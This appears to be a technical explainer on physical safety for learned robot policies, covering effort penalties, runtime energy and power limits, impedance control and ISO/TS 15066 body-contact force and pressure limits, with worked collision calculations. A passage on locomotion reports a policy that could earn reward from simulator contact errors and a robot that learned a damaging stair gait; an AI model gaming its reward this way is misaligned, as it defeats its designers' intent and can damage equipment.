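# Energy limits and effort penalties for keeping learned robot policies safe

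## Energy, force and the two places a limit can sit

A learned robot policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into commands for its motors. Engineers train it on demonstrations or by trial and error instead of writing its rules by hand, and robots have learned skills this way that nobody knows how to program. But nobody can tell from inspecting the network what it will command in a situation that was not part of its training. If the robot is an arm sharing a workbench with people, a bad command can make it hit someone.

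Engineers have two broad ways to keep such a robot gentle. They can penalize physical effort during training, so that the policy learns movements that need little of it. Or they can put a limit in the controller, between the policy and the motors, that keeps energy, power or force below a set amount whatever the policy outputs. Both methods produce slow, soft movement in normal operation, but they support very different claims about what the robot will do when something goes wrong. Anyone who builds or evaluates such a robot has to know which claim each safeguard supports.

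### One moving arm

Suppose a robot arm's hand moves at 1 m/s and has an effective mass of 3 kg, which is less than the mass of the whole arm. Effective mass is the share of the arm's inertia that a body would meet at that point and in that direction, and it changes with the arm's pose.

Kinetic energy, the energy of motion, is half the mass times the square of the speed. A 3 kg arm moving at 1 m/s therefore has ½ × 3 × 1² = 1.5 joules (J), roughly the energy needed to lift an apple by a metre. At 2 m/s the same arm has 6 J.

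Work is force times the distance over which the force acts. Stopping the hand takes 1.5 J of work, so the force needed depends on the distance available. A steady push of 15 newtons (N) stops the hand over 10 cm, but stopping it over 1 cm takes 150 N. Pressure is force divided by contact area, so 150 N produces 15 N/cm² through a 10 cm² pad and 300 N/cm² through a 0.5 cm² tool edge. Power is the rate at which energy flows, measured in watts (W). It equals force times speed or, at a robot's joint, torque (turning force) times the speed of rotation. The 10 cm stop lasts 0.2 s and averages 7.5 W, while the 1 cm stop lasts 0.02 s and averages 75 W.

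All of these stops involve the same 1.5 J, so a figure in joules only partly determines what the contact is like. It also doesn't specify how much of the energy reaches the person. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, simulate this same arm, 3 kg at 1 m/s, hitting a 1 kg body part that is free to move, with a spring between them to represent soft tissue. When the spring is at its shortest, the two masses move together at about 0.75 m/s and the spring holds 0.375 J, a quarter of the arm's initial energy. (At 5 N/m, their spring is far softer than flesh. It takes 0.6 s and nearly 40 cm to compress, which makes the plot easy to read.) If a wall behind the body part keeps it from recoiling, the contact is clamped, and in this model the full 1.5 J goes into the tissue.

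### From the policy to the motors

A policy rarely drives the motors directly. It usually outputs a target for where the hand or joints should go next, and a much faster loop turns that target into torque. The policy runs slowly because it often has to process camera images.

A policy updates far more slowly than the control loop beneath it. The arm in *Compliance for Free* (2026) gets a new plan from its policy about 10 times a second, and the one in *Multi-Resolution Tactile Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Manipulation* (2026) gets a new target 15 times a second. In both, the loop underneath runs 1,000 times a second. The humanoid in *Language-Forcing* (2026) receives 50 commands per second, but it executes 20 of them before requesting more, so 0.4 s passes between plans. Computing each plan takes another 91 milliseconds on average. A hand moving at 1 m/s covers 40 cm in 0.4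 s, but only a millimetre in one cycle of a 1,000-per-second loop. Anything that has to react to a person who has just leaned in should therefore run in the fast loop.

The policy's own update rate still affects task success. *Wrench-ACT* (2026) had a robot insert an industrial connector and slowed only the policy. The robot succeeded in 80% of trials at 50 updates a second, 36% at 30 and 12% at 1. Each reduced rate had 25 trials, so those figures are rough, but the drop from 80% is too big to be chance.

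The fast loop usually performs impedance control. The idea goes back to 1985, when Hogan, in *Impedance Control*, argued that controlling position alone or force alone is inadequate for a robot in contact with something, and that the controller must also govern how the two relate. In practice the controller makes the arm behave as if a spring and a damper joined the hand to its target. *IMPACT* (2026) writes the law in its usual form:

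F = K·e − D·v

Here e is the distance from the hand to the target, v is the hand's velocity, K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring and D is the damping, which resists motion. The controller then works out the joint torques that produce the force F.

*Compliance for Free* uses 300 N/m as a conventional stiffness for one of its comparison policies. At that stiffness, if an obstacle stops the hand 10 cm short of its target, the arm pushes with 300 × 0.1 = 30 N. The imaginary spring holds ½ × 300 × 0.1² = 1.5 J, the same energy as the moving arm, even though nothing is moving. If the obstacle were removed, the controller would accelerate a 3 kg hand to 1 m/s, ignoring damping.

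A robot with a soft spring can still be unsafe, because the force is stiffness times distance and the policy sets the distance. With a stiffness of 300 N/m, a target one metre past the obstacle produces 300 N. In *Compliance for Free* the main policy also sets the stiffness K, and doubling K while the spring is stretched by 10 cm adds another 1.5 J without any outside push.

In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) trained one policy to hold its pose against random shoves, using a very soft controller, and another to yield to shoves, using a stiff one. They then pushed on the hand and measured how far it moved. The arm resisted about five times as strongly under the first policy as under the second, although the first policy's controller was 32 times softer. The policy reads the displaced position and moves its target to compensate, so the resistance a person feels when pushing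 the arm depends on both the policy and the controller.

A clamp does bound the force. The real-robot set-up that Bronars and colleagues describe cuts each torque to the joint's limit before sending it to the motor, and restricts how fast the torque may change. *Multi-Resolution Tactile Imitation Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Manipulation* caps the target instead, at 7.5 cm of movement per step. The effect of such a cap depends on where each step is measured from. If it is measured from the hand's actual position, the spring can never stretch far. If it is measured from the previous target, the spring can stretch further with each step while the arm is blocked.

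A robot's built-in limits may serve some purpose other than protecting people. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* lists the limits for a common research arm, including a maximum hand speed of 3.0 m/s and a maximum rate of change for joint torque. A command that violates a necessary condition aborts the motion. At 3.0 m/s, a hand with an effective mass of 3 kg carries 13.5 J, nine times the energy in the running example. Franka Robotics' *Franka Research 3* says that the internal supervision in the arm's low-level interface "only prevents self-damage", and that protecting the operator depends on custom rules that users add.

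A fast control loop is not necessarily a safeguard. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid in which a slow layer interprets scenes and language, a second layer issues joint targets 200 times a second, and a third sends commands to the actuators 1,000 times a second. The third layer is a neural network of 10 million parameters, trained entirely in simulation, which replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. Figure says it keeps motion safe and stable. That may well be true, but it describes trained behaviour, so it is a claim about the policy. A limit would have to sit below that network or be built into its output.

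### Where the penalty acts and where the limit acts

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy attempts a task many times, and each attempt, which ends in success, failure or time-out, is an episode. The engineer writes a formula, called the reward, that scores each step. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the average sum of rewards over an episode, with later rewards counting for a little less.

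An effort penalty is a term in that formula that lowers the score for torque, power or energy used. Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, give a compact example. Their simulated motor has to swing a rod upright and hold it there, and the reward is

r = 1 / (1 + |sin β − 1| + 0.1·|tanh ω| + 0.01·|τ|)

where β is the rod's angle, ω its speed of rotation and τ the motor's torque. A motionless upright rod with no torque scores 1, the maximum. A horizontal rod adds 1 to the denominator, and so do 100 units of torque. The weights are in effect an exchange rate: training favours any torque that buys enough uprightness. (The torque term was there to suppress oscillation, as effort terms often are. Nobody set its weight by asking what a person could tolerate.)

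The penalty affects a policy only by changing its parameters during training. On the finished robot, the parameters normally stay fixed and the reward is no longer computed. A policy trained purely by imitating demonstrations has no reward to which a penalty could be added.

A runtime limit acts on each command just before the motors carry it out. *Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning with ProMP Reparameterization and Energy Awareness* (2025) has a layer that computes the power a command would deliver and multiplies the command by a factor between 0 and 1. If the command would deliver 40 W and the cap is 10 W, the factor is at most a quarter. The same layer keeps an energy tank, which tracks how much energy the controller may still use, and reduces the command further as the tank nears empty. Universal Robots' *Configurable Safety Functions* lists simpler limits for industrial arms, with settings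 that cap speed, force, momentum, power, and the time and distance the robot needs to stop.

The penalty and the scaling factor behave differently in a novel situation, meaning a state outside those the policy met in training. The network returns a command for any input, but the penalty has shaped those commands only where the input resembles the training data. The scaling factor is calculated from the command and the measured motion, and its formula doesn't depend on how familiar the scene is. It can still fail if a sensor or the robot model is wrong, and it can't remove energy already in the arm. If it cuts new power to zero, a hand moving at 1 m/s still has its 1.5 J of kinetic energy.

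A robot can meet novel situations even in simple tasks. Bronars and colleagues trained policies in simulation for simple reaching, then ran them on the real arm with nothing in the way. With stiff, heavily damped controllers, the arm often broke into fast oscillation. The controller was stable when it received smooth commands. The oscillation came mostly from the policy reacting to sensor readings that had been very unlikely in simulation. Across all the controller settings they tried, sending commands less often reduced the share of runs with jitter from 21.8% at 100 commands a second to 5.0% at 10.

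### Three kinds of claim

Safety claims about learned robots tend to share a vocabulary, and "energy-safe" can mean at least three things.

It can mean that, averaged over training episodes, a penalised policy used less energy or exceeded a threshold less often. This is evidence about similar situations, but averages hide rare events. If 999 episodes peak at 1 J and one peaks at 100 J, the mean peak is about 1.1 J. Training against a strict threshold does not guarantee that the policy will stay within it either. In *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*, Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025) ended a training episode at any violation of an energy limit, but they say the resulting policy still has no guarantee, because a learned estimate of risk can be wrong. For the guarantee, they rely on a filter that checks each command on the working robot. The filter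 can spoil the task by overriding the policy, and they recommend using both the training limit and the filter.

It can also mean a mathematical bound, which applies whenever its assumptions hold, even in unfamiliar situations. The usual bound is passivity, which means that the controlled robot cannot give out more energy than it stored at the start plus what it received from outside. The 2023 paper by Zanella, Palli and colleagues proves a version for a robot with an energy tank. Over each control step, the robot's mechanical energy plus the energy left in the tank rises by no more than the energy that outside forces put in. The proof assumes that the motors hold a constant torque throughout the step. Its great advantage is that it does not depend on how the policy was trained. However, it does not limit how much energy the robot stores at the start, so a passive robot with a large store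 can still hit hard.

The last meaning is a measured limit on contact with a body. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the pressure at which pain began. Such thresholds describe people under particular test conditions and don't depend on which robot is used, but they do not by themselves restrain any robot.

A usable safety argument generally has to connect a bound to a measurement, and that connection needs checking too. If a controller limits the robot's hand in the running example to 1.5 J by capping its speed at 1 m/s, the limit holds only while the hand's effective mass is at most 3 kg. In a pose where the effective mass is 5 kg, the controller still allows 1 m/s, and the energy is 2.5 J. Measurements are also needed to determine whether 1.5 J hurts a person's hand, which depends on the stiffness of the tissue,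 the area of contact and whether the person's hand can move away.

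## Setting the limit from what the body tolerates

For robots that work beside people, the energy limit usually comes from how much force and pressure a person can tolerate. The common source is *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), better known as ISO/TS 15066, from the International Organization for Standardization. Its methods for sharing a workspace include power and force limiting, which allows a moving robot to touch someone as long as the contact stays under set limits. The document lists those limits for each part of the body, with force in newtons and pressure in newtons per square centimetre. An engineer then has to convert them into a speed or an energy that a controller can enforce.

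The limits are guidance, not requirements, because they are in an annex that ISO labels informative. According to a note in the document's introduction, the values are expected to change in future editions. ISO has listed the document for revision since June 2025, although that year's new edition of the main standard for industrial robot systems adopted the same limits. The document covers only industrial robots, so the maker of a household humanoid can't claim to comply with it, though ISO says its principles can be useful elsewhere.

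### Where the force and pressure limits come from

The pressure limits come from the University of Mainz study mentioned in the previous section. According to DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, the 100 volunteers were aged 18 to 66. Of these, 57 were men and 40 were metalworkers. A machine pressed a small, square plunger with rounded edges against the skin three times at each of the 29 places, steadily increasing the force each time. The thresholds varied a lot between people.

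ISO therefore had to pick a point in a wide distribution. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), which prints the table that ISO adopted, says that each pressure limit is the third quartile of the measured thresholds, so three quarters of the volunteers began to feel pain at or below the limit. A contact right at the limit would have hurt most of the Mainz volunteers a little, although people often call these values pain thresholds, which suggests that a contact within them is painless.

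According to DGUV, the force limits come from a review of 180 published sources and mark the onset of injuries below level 1 (minor injury) on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The table's pressure limits are therefore based on pain and its force limits on very slight injury, and a contact has to satisfy both. The pressure limit deals with edges and corners, while the force limit matters for broad or padded surfaces, which can overload deeper tissue or knock someone over even when the pressure on the skin is low.

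The table below gives the limits for slow or sustained pressing, which ISO calls quasi-static contact. Where a region has several measured places, the table lists the lowest pressure limit among them. The last column is the force limit divided by that pressure limit. The force limit is stricter for contact areas larger than this value, and the pressure limit is stricter for smaller ones.

| Body region | Force limit (N) | Lowest pressure limit (N/cm²) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Area at which the limits meet (cm²) |
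|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 130 | 110 | 150 | 1.2 |
| Face | 65 | 110 | 75 | 0.6 |
| Neck | 150 | 140 | 50 | 1.1 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 160 | 35 | 1.3 |
| Chest | 140 | 120 | 25 | 1.2 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 140 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Pelvis | 180 | 210 | 25 | 0.9 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 150 | 190 | 30 | 0.8 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 | 180 | 40 | 0.9 |
| Hands and fingers | 140 | 190 | 75 | 0.7 |
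| Thighs and knees | 220 | 220 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Lower legs | 130 | 210 | 60 | 0.6 |

With a contact area of 1 cm², force is the stricter limit for the face, abdomen, pelvis, arms, hands and lower legs. Pressure is stricter at the most sensitive points of the skull, neck, shoulders and chest, and the two limits are equally strict for the thighs and knees. The contact areas in the table assume that the force spreads evenly, but the pressure limits apply to the peak, which near an edge is higher than the average. A real tool therefore needs more area than the table lists before force becomes the stricter limit.

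Permitted speed is proportional to contact area only while pressure is the stricter limit. Zanella and colleagues, whose 2026 review works through ISO's method in detail, conclude from this proportionality that going from 1 to 2 cm² would allow twice the speed. But on the face, force is already the stricter limit at 1 cm². The 65 N allowed there produces an average of 65 N/cm², well under the pressure limit of 110 N/cm², so enlarging the contact area doesn't raise the permitted speed.

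For a brief impact in which the body part can recoil, called transient contact, ISO doubles both the force and the pressure limit. Zanella and colleagues say a transient contact lasts at most half a second. The factor of 2 comes from two earlier publications, not from the Mainz study, which only pressed slowly. DGUV considers it cautious because the literature generally gives factors above 2. The limits for the skull, forehead and face do not increase, so the limit for the face is 65 N however short the contact.

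### From a permitted force to a permitted speed

A controller can't directly enforce a limit of 65 N on an impact, because the force builds up within milliseconds of contact. It has to keep the robot slow enough beforehand. ISO calculates the maximum speed using the model from the previous section, two masses with a spring between them.

The robot's hand has an effective mass mR and approaches at speed v. The body part has an effective mass mH, and the tissue between them is a spring of stiffness k. The force in the spring should not exceed the limit F.

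A spring compressed by a distance x pushes back with a force kx and stores ½kx² of energy. When the force is F, the compression is F/k, so the energy in the tissue is

U = F² / 2k

The force peaks when the spring is at its shortest. At that moment both masses are moving at the same speed, since otherwise the gap between them would still be changing. Momentum is the same before and after, so the shared speed is mR·v / (mR + mH). The robot started with ½·mR·v² of kinetic energy. Subtracting what the two masses still have at their shared speed leaves the energy that went into the spring:

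½ · (mR·mH / (mR + mH)) · v²

Setting this equal to F²/2k and solving for v gives the highest permitted speed:

v = F · √((1/mR + 1/mH) / k)

The robot's kinetic energy at that speed is (1 + mR/mH) · F²/2k. It is larger than the tissue energy because some of it goes into pushing the body part away. (The final form of the speed equation in Zanella and colleagues has a slip that leaves the tissue energy outside the square root and drops a factor of 2. For the face it would give 0.018 m/s instead of the correct 0.15.)

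Permitted speed is proportional to the force limit, so doubling the limit for a transient contact doubles the permitted speed and quadruples the permitted energy. Stiffness has a weaker effect, as tissue four times as stiff halves the permitted speed. ISO's derivation assumes that the collision dissipates all the energy the two masses lose, but Zanella and colleagues point out that the result doesn't need this assumption. The load on the tissue has already peaked by the time the masses begin to separate, so the result is the same whether or not they bounce.

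In this model, v is the relative speed, so capping the robot at 0.15 m/s doesn't keep the impact at 0.15 m/s if someone turns their head toward it at 0.5 m/s. The model also treats the robot as a mass that coasts into the person, whereas a real robot's motors may keep pushing. The spring-like controller from the previous section, with a stiffness of 300 N/m, reaches 65 N when the policy's target lies 22 cm beyond the face, however slowly the hand arrived. A speed limit derived from this model therefore covers only the impact, and the pressing that follows needs its own force limit.

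### The face, worked through

ISO treats the head as an effective mass of 4.4 kg. For the robot, we can use the 5.545 kg that Zanella and colleagues calculate for a Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm, with no gripper or load. The force limit is 65 N and the stiffness is 75 N/mm, or 75,000 N/m.

The tissue energy is 65² / (2 × 75,000) = 0.028 J, and the tissue compresses by 0.9 mm. The permitted speed is 65 × √((1/5.545 + 1/4.4) / 75,000) = 0.15 m/s. At that speed the robot has 0.064 J of kinetic energy. If the head is against a wall and can't recoil, mH is in effect infinite and the term 1/mH disappears. The permitted speed then falls to 0.10 m/s and the robot's energy to 0.028 J, the same as the tissue energy.

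These energies are very small; 0.028 J would lift an apple about 2 cm. In this model, the 3 kg arm from the previous section, which has 1.5 J of kinetic energy at 1 m/s, would hit a free head with 366 N, more than five times the limit.

The same arm hitting a person's hand is a closer case. ISO gives the hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm. A free hand moves away easily, so the force peaks at 194 N, below the 280 N limit for transient contact. If the hand is flat on a table, the same 1.5 J produces a peak force of 474 N, more than three times the 140 N limit for a trapped hand. These comparisons don't account for the pressure under an edge.

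### How heavy the robot is at the point of contact

Only mR in the formula depends on the robot, and there are two ways to estimate it. ISO's method adds the load to half the total mass of the moving parts, which gives the 5.545 kg used above for the Panda. The calculation is simple but needs data that can be hard to get. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, assessed four commercial robots and found reliable manufacturer's figures for the masses of the moving parts for only one.

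The other way is to calculate the effective mass for the robot's current pose and for a particular direction of contact:

m = 1 / (uᵀ · J · M⁻¹ · Jᵀ · u)

Here u is the direction of contact, M is the arm's joint inertia matrix, and J is the matrix that converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. The effective mass is the force applied to the hand in direction u divided by the hand's resulting acceleration in that direction. A bent arm gives way easily because its joints can turn. An arm stretched out straight can't give way along its own length, so its effective mass in that direction becomes very large. Kirschner and colleagues note that ISO says contact in such poses should be avoided altogether.

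To see how much the choice matters, Zanella and colleagues placed a simulated Panda's hand at points on a 5 cm grid, always facing down, and calculated the effective mass in 20 directions at each point. They compared the speeds permitted with these masses to those permitted with the constant 5.545 kg. The table gives their average speeds in metres per second. The last three columns are calculated from the percentages they report. "Free" means a transient contact, for which the limits are doubled except at the head, and "clamped" means that the body part can't move and the limits aren't doubled.

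| Body region | Free, mass from pose | Free, constant mass | Clamped, mass from pose | Clamped, constant mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Face | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Neck | 1.62 | 1.36 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| Back and shoulders | 1.77 | 1.01 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Chest | 1.55 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Abdomen | 1.74 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Pelvis | 1.80 | 1.04 | 0.88 | 0.48 |
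| Upper arms and elbows | 1.68 | 1.24 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 1.69 | 1.32 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Hands and fingers | 2.21 | 1.99 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Thighs and knees | 1.54 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Lower legs | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.22 |

The row for hands looks too high. Under the formula, it corresponds to a force limit of about 200 N, but the table that ISO adopted lists 140 N. With 140 N, the constant-mass speeds are 1.39 m/s when the hand is free and 0.22 m/s when it is clamped. By the same check, the chest row is about a tenth too high and the skull row is slightly too low. The other rows agree with the force limits, so they also assume a contact area large enough for force to be the stricter limit. A small contact area would lower the speeds.

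Calculating the mass from the pose raises the average permitted speed for the face by about 40%, because the Panda's effective mass in these poses is typically nearer 1.6 kg than 5.5 kg. The first and third columns are averages over many poses and directions. They show how much speed an engineer could gain, but they are not limits to program in, because a robot that always moved at the average speed would be too fast wherever its effective mass was above average. As Zanella and colleagues say, the constant can also be too low in some poses, where it permits too high a speed.

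A learned policy makes this worse because its path isn't fixed in advance. An engineer who programs a fixed path can check the effective mass along it, but a policy in a situation it wasn't trained on may move the arm into any pose the controller allows. A speed limit based on the poses seen in testing therefore depends partly on the policy keeping to those poses. The controller has to recalculate the effective mass as the arm moves, or use the largest value possible for the arm with its heaviest load.

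A simpler option in the clamped case is to limit the kinetic energy of the whole arm, which is never less than ½mv² for the effective mass at any point and in any direction. If the controller keeps this total below 0.028 J, the impact on a clamped face stays within the force limit in every pose, and nobody has to predict the direction of contact. The robot must move even more slowly, however, because the total includes energy from movement that would never reach the person.

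### When the body part cannot move away

Compared with free contact, clamping lowers the permitted speed most for light body parts. In the model, clamping divides the permitted speed by √(1 + mR/mH), before any change in the force limit. For the 5.545 kg robot, this factor is 1.04 for a thigh, 1.5 for the head and 3.2 for a hand. ISO assigns the thigh 75 kg because a standing person can't pull the leg away.

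ISO's text is unclear about which case applies. Kirschner and colleagues found that it defines the two kinds of contact twice, first only by whether the body part can recoil, and then also by how long the contact lasts. Many collaborative robots stop or back away when they detect a collision, so a robot can hit a hand that is flat on a table and release it a fraction of a second later. The contact is quasi-static by the first definition because the hand was trapped, but too short to be quasi-static by the second. A guide they quote from TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, classifies contact by duration and would count this one as transient.

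Two engineers could follow the same ISO document in good faith and set speed limits that differ by a factor of about six. For a 5.545 kg robot that might hit a hand, the permitted speed is 1.39 m/s if the engineer classes the contact as transient and uses ISO's 0.6 kg for the hand. It falls to 0.43 m/s if the engineer keeps the transient limit but treats the hand as immovable, and to 0.22 m/s if the engineer also applies the 140 N limit without doubling it for transient contact. Kirschner and colleagues consider all three readings possible, although ISO gives no formula for the last one and expects a measurement instead.

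Zanella and colleagues conclude that the ISO standard may understate the risk when someone is trapped. They compared the speeds permitted for an immovable body part with those from a version of ISO's method that uses the lower, quasi-static limits but still lets the body part recoil. That version permits higher speeds, with the largest differences for the neck, hands and arms. For a hand and the 5.545 kg robot, it permits 0.69 m/s. At that speed, the model predicts a force of about 450 N on a trapped hand, against a limit of 140 N.

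The finding comes from calculation rather than collisions with people or test devices, but the mechanics are simple and it concerns the accidents that matter most. DGUV says that clamped hands and lower arms usually determine the design of a shared workstation, and it advises preventing clamping of any other body part. Treating the body part as immovable and using the undoubled limit is therefore the right default wherever the robot works near a table, a fixture or a wall. The higher speeds are justified only where the layout rules out trapping.

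### Which part of the body

If the robot can't tell which part of a person it might hit, the limit for the face applies everywhere. For the Panda, that limit is 0.10 m/s when clamping is possible. It could move at well over 1 m/s if it were certain to hit only a torso that is free to recoil. Zanella and colleagues put the difference at more than a factor of ten and argue for perception systems that track people and adjust the limit as they move. They say most industrial installations don't have such systems, partly because the technology isn't reliable enough yet.

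A learned policy gives a further reason for caution, because systems that recognise people in camera images are usually learned too and can fail in the same unfamiliar scenes as the policy. If the controller raises the speed limit from 0.10 to 1 m/s whenever the recognition system detects no head nearby, a missed detection would allow the robot to move at up to 1 m/s near a person's head.

DGUV takes a more mechanical approach and advises keeping the head and neck out of the robot's reach by design, using monitored position limits, a suitable layout and, where risks remain, transparent guards. The robot must never contact the eyes or larynx. With the head excluded, the limits for hands and arms determine the speed, and they allow two or three times as much as the head limits would. This works at a bench where the robot stays at table height, but not for a mobile humanoid that hands things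 to people or for a robot in a home where a child may be sitting on the floor. The boundary must also be a rated safety function. It isn't enough that a policy has always kept the robot's hand below shoulder height in testing, because DGUV doesn't allow engineers to rely on limits that aren't safety functions when they measure contact forces.

### What newer measurements change

The force limits and the doubling were provisional from the start. A later report for DGUV by the Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, says that the existing limits come from a literature survey and that nobody verified them in experiments with human subjects. That is fair except for the pressure limits for slow pressing, which came from tests with the Mainz volunteers.

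Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, report the institute's attempt to fill the gap. Between 2015 and 2019 the team collected about 29,000 results. For slow pressing they used the same machine as the Mainz researchers. For impacts they used a pendulum, which they released from a little higher each time until the volunteer said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones that played nature sounds so they wouldn't tense their muscles before a blow. The team tested both a small metal block and a broad foam pad. They left out the neck muscle because the physicians judged a blow there too dangerous.

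For clamping of the face, they recommend limits of 50 N and 30 N/cm², compared with the current 65 N and 110 N/cm². For impacts to the face, they recommend 70 N and 50 N/cm². The clamping force limit would fall by about a quarter and the pressure limit by almost three quarters, so pressure would be the stricter limit for contact areas up to 1.7 cm², instead of 0.6 cm². For the 5.545 kg robot and a clamped face, the permitted speed would fall from 0.10 m/s to 0.08 m/s with a broad contact and to 0.05 m/s with a 1 cm² contact.

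For hands, Behrens and Pliske's force limits are 130 to 190 N for clamping and 250 to 480 N for impacts, which fit ISO's current 140 and 280 N reasonably well. Their chest limits are much lower than ISO's. ISO permits 280 N in a brief impact on the chest, while volunteers' thresholds led Behrens and Pliske to 110 N at the breastbone and 120 N at the chest muscle. An impact within the current limit can therefore be well above the pain threshold. This doesn't show that 280 N injures people, since ISO's force limits are meant to prevent slight injury, not pain.

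The doubling isn't reliable as a general rule either. At 14 of the 25 places the team tested outside the head and face, the measured ratio of impact force to clamping force was below 2. Across all 25, it ranged from 1.2 at the breastbone to 2.8 at a finger joint.

A control group of 11 people took the same slow-pressing test as the Mainz volunteers. Pain began at similar forces in the two studies, but the pressures were much higher in Mainz, especially over soft tissue. This suggests that the large gap in pressure limits comes from how the researchers measured or processed the pressure, not from differences between the volunteers. Behrens and Pliske say they do not believe the Mainz values are people's actual pain thresholds, and they cite a 2019 South Korean study with results close to their own. Another study, *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds in Physical Contact*,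 reports a third quartile of 23 N/cm² at its third body point. If its numbering follows ISO's, that point is the jaw muscle, for which the current limit is 110 N/cm². Eleven people are a small group on which to base a standard, but the evidence now points toward pressure limits well below the current ones for soft tissue.

The current method also errs in the other direction, by treating the face as too stiff. In the slow-pressing tests with the metal block, pain in the jaw muscle began on average at 21 N, after the block had moved in 6.7 mm. That gives a stiffness of about 3 N/mm, far below the 75 N/mm that the standard method assumes for the face. Some of the movement may have been the head shifting in its support, and a broader contact would meet more resistance. Still, softer tissue absorbs more energy before it reaches a given force. If the force rose evenly over those 6.7 mm, the tissue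 absorbed about 0.07 J before pain began, more than twice the 0.028 J that the standard calculation allows at 65 N.

So the current limits may be too high for the force and pressure a face can take, while the calculation sets too low a limit on the energy that produces them. Engineers can't count on these two errors cancelling, because their relative size will differ for a forehead, where there is little soft tissue over the bone. Until ISO publishes new values, an engineer can combine the lower force and pressure limits with the existing stiffness values. For the clamped face and a broad contact, that gives an energy limit of about 0.017 J.

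## Penalising or constraining effort during training

An engineer who has a limit, such as 0.028 J for a clamped face, can first act on it during training, using either an effort penalty or a training constraint, which bounds a quantity such as energy use separately from the reward. Most of the evidence comes from walking robots, whose developers wanted to save battery charge and reduce strain on the motors, so it is more relevant to effort than to collisions with people.

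### What each penalty measures

A simulator computes the torque τ and speed q̇ of every joint at each step, along with the contact forces. Penalties combine these quantities in different ways.

| Penalty on | What raises it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Squared torque | Any motor torque, including torque that only holds the arm up | Speed: a fast limb that coasts adds nothing |
| Signed power, τ·q̇ | Work the motors put in, minus work they absorb | Steady pressing; braking at one joint hides driving at another |
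| Absolute power | Driving and braking alike | Steady pressing; energy that something other than the motors absorbs |
| Positive power | Driving only | Steady pressing; how the limb comes to a stop |
| Foot-force jerk | Sudden changes in the force on the feet | Steady force, however large; contact anywhere else |
| Collisions | Contact on chosen body parts | How hard the contact is |

The three power penalties differ for the 3 kg hand from the first section. Its motors do 1.5 J of work to bring it to 1 m/s. They absorb 1.5 J if they also stop it, but nothing if a person's body stops it. Ignoring friction, signed power adds up to zero for the controlled stop and 1.5 J for the collision. Absolute power adds up to 3 J for the controlled stop and 1.5 J for the collision, so this penalty alone slightly favours hitting the person. Positive power adds up to 1.5 J in both cases. Other reward terms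 would normally outweigh the difference, but none of the three penalties measures the energy the person's body absorbs.

A bigger gap is that mechanical power doesn't capture steady pressing. If an arm traps someone's wrist and pushes with 30 N, nothing moves, so mechanical power is zero under all three definitions. Squared torque does include the torque used to push, but doesn't distinguish it from the torque that holds up the arm's own weight.

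Engineers have chosen between the power penalties for reasons unrelated to injury. In *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision*, Agarwal, Kumar and colleagues (2022) penalised the absolute value of power because a policy could otherwise earn reward from errors in simulated contact. On level ground, a real robot's joints can't keep absorbing more energy than its motors put in, but a simulated robot's joints sometimes can, for example if a foot sinks slightly into the floor and the simulator pushes it out too hard. When the joints absorb this extra energy, signed power becomes negative, and penalising it rewards the policy.

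The penalty also depends on whether the absolute value is taken before or after summing power over the joints. Agarwal and colleagues' formula, as printed, takes it after, so if one joint delivers 20 W while another absorbs 20 W, the penalty is zero. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*, take it at each joint before summing, which gives 40 W. Their reason is that a motor doesn't recharge the battery when it brakes.

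Choi, Kim and Kim (2026) argue in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* that penalising absolute power also penalises the braking that keeps a humanoid's torso stable. They penalise only positive power, and remove the penalty before the last stage of training.

Agarwal and colleagues' reward also penalised foot-force jerk, dragging the feet and any contact at the thighs and calves, all to prevent damage to the robot. The contact penalty is the same for a light brush and a heavy blow. They compared their four-legged robot with a blind version, apparently trained with the same reward, which still learned a gait that damaged it. The blind robot got down the stairs in every trial, but by falling onto each step and then steadying itself, and the impacts detached its rear right hip.

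### What penalties have achieved

Effort penalties make ordinary movement more economical and often smoother. In *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021) trained a 12 kg four-legged robot with a reward for moving at a target speed, a bonus for staying up and a penalty on signed power. Without a specified gait, the robot learned to walk at 0.375 m/s, trot at 0.9 m/s and bounce at 1.5 m/s, and the same sequences of footfalls appeared on the real robot. In simulation, walking took 30.7 J per metre, compared with 87.0 J for a conventional controller that plans with a model of the robot. Bouncing saved little, taking 90.7 J per metre compared with the conventional controller's 93.9 J.

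When Fu and colleagues removed the energy term, every policy tapped its feet rapidly, which could burn out real motors. The energy term also reduced torque, foot slip and joint speed, although the reward had no terms for them. It did not control ground impacts, so for rough ground Fu and colleagues suggest penalising them separately to limit wear on the robot.

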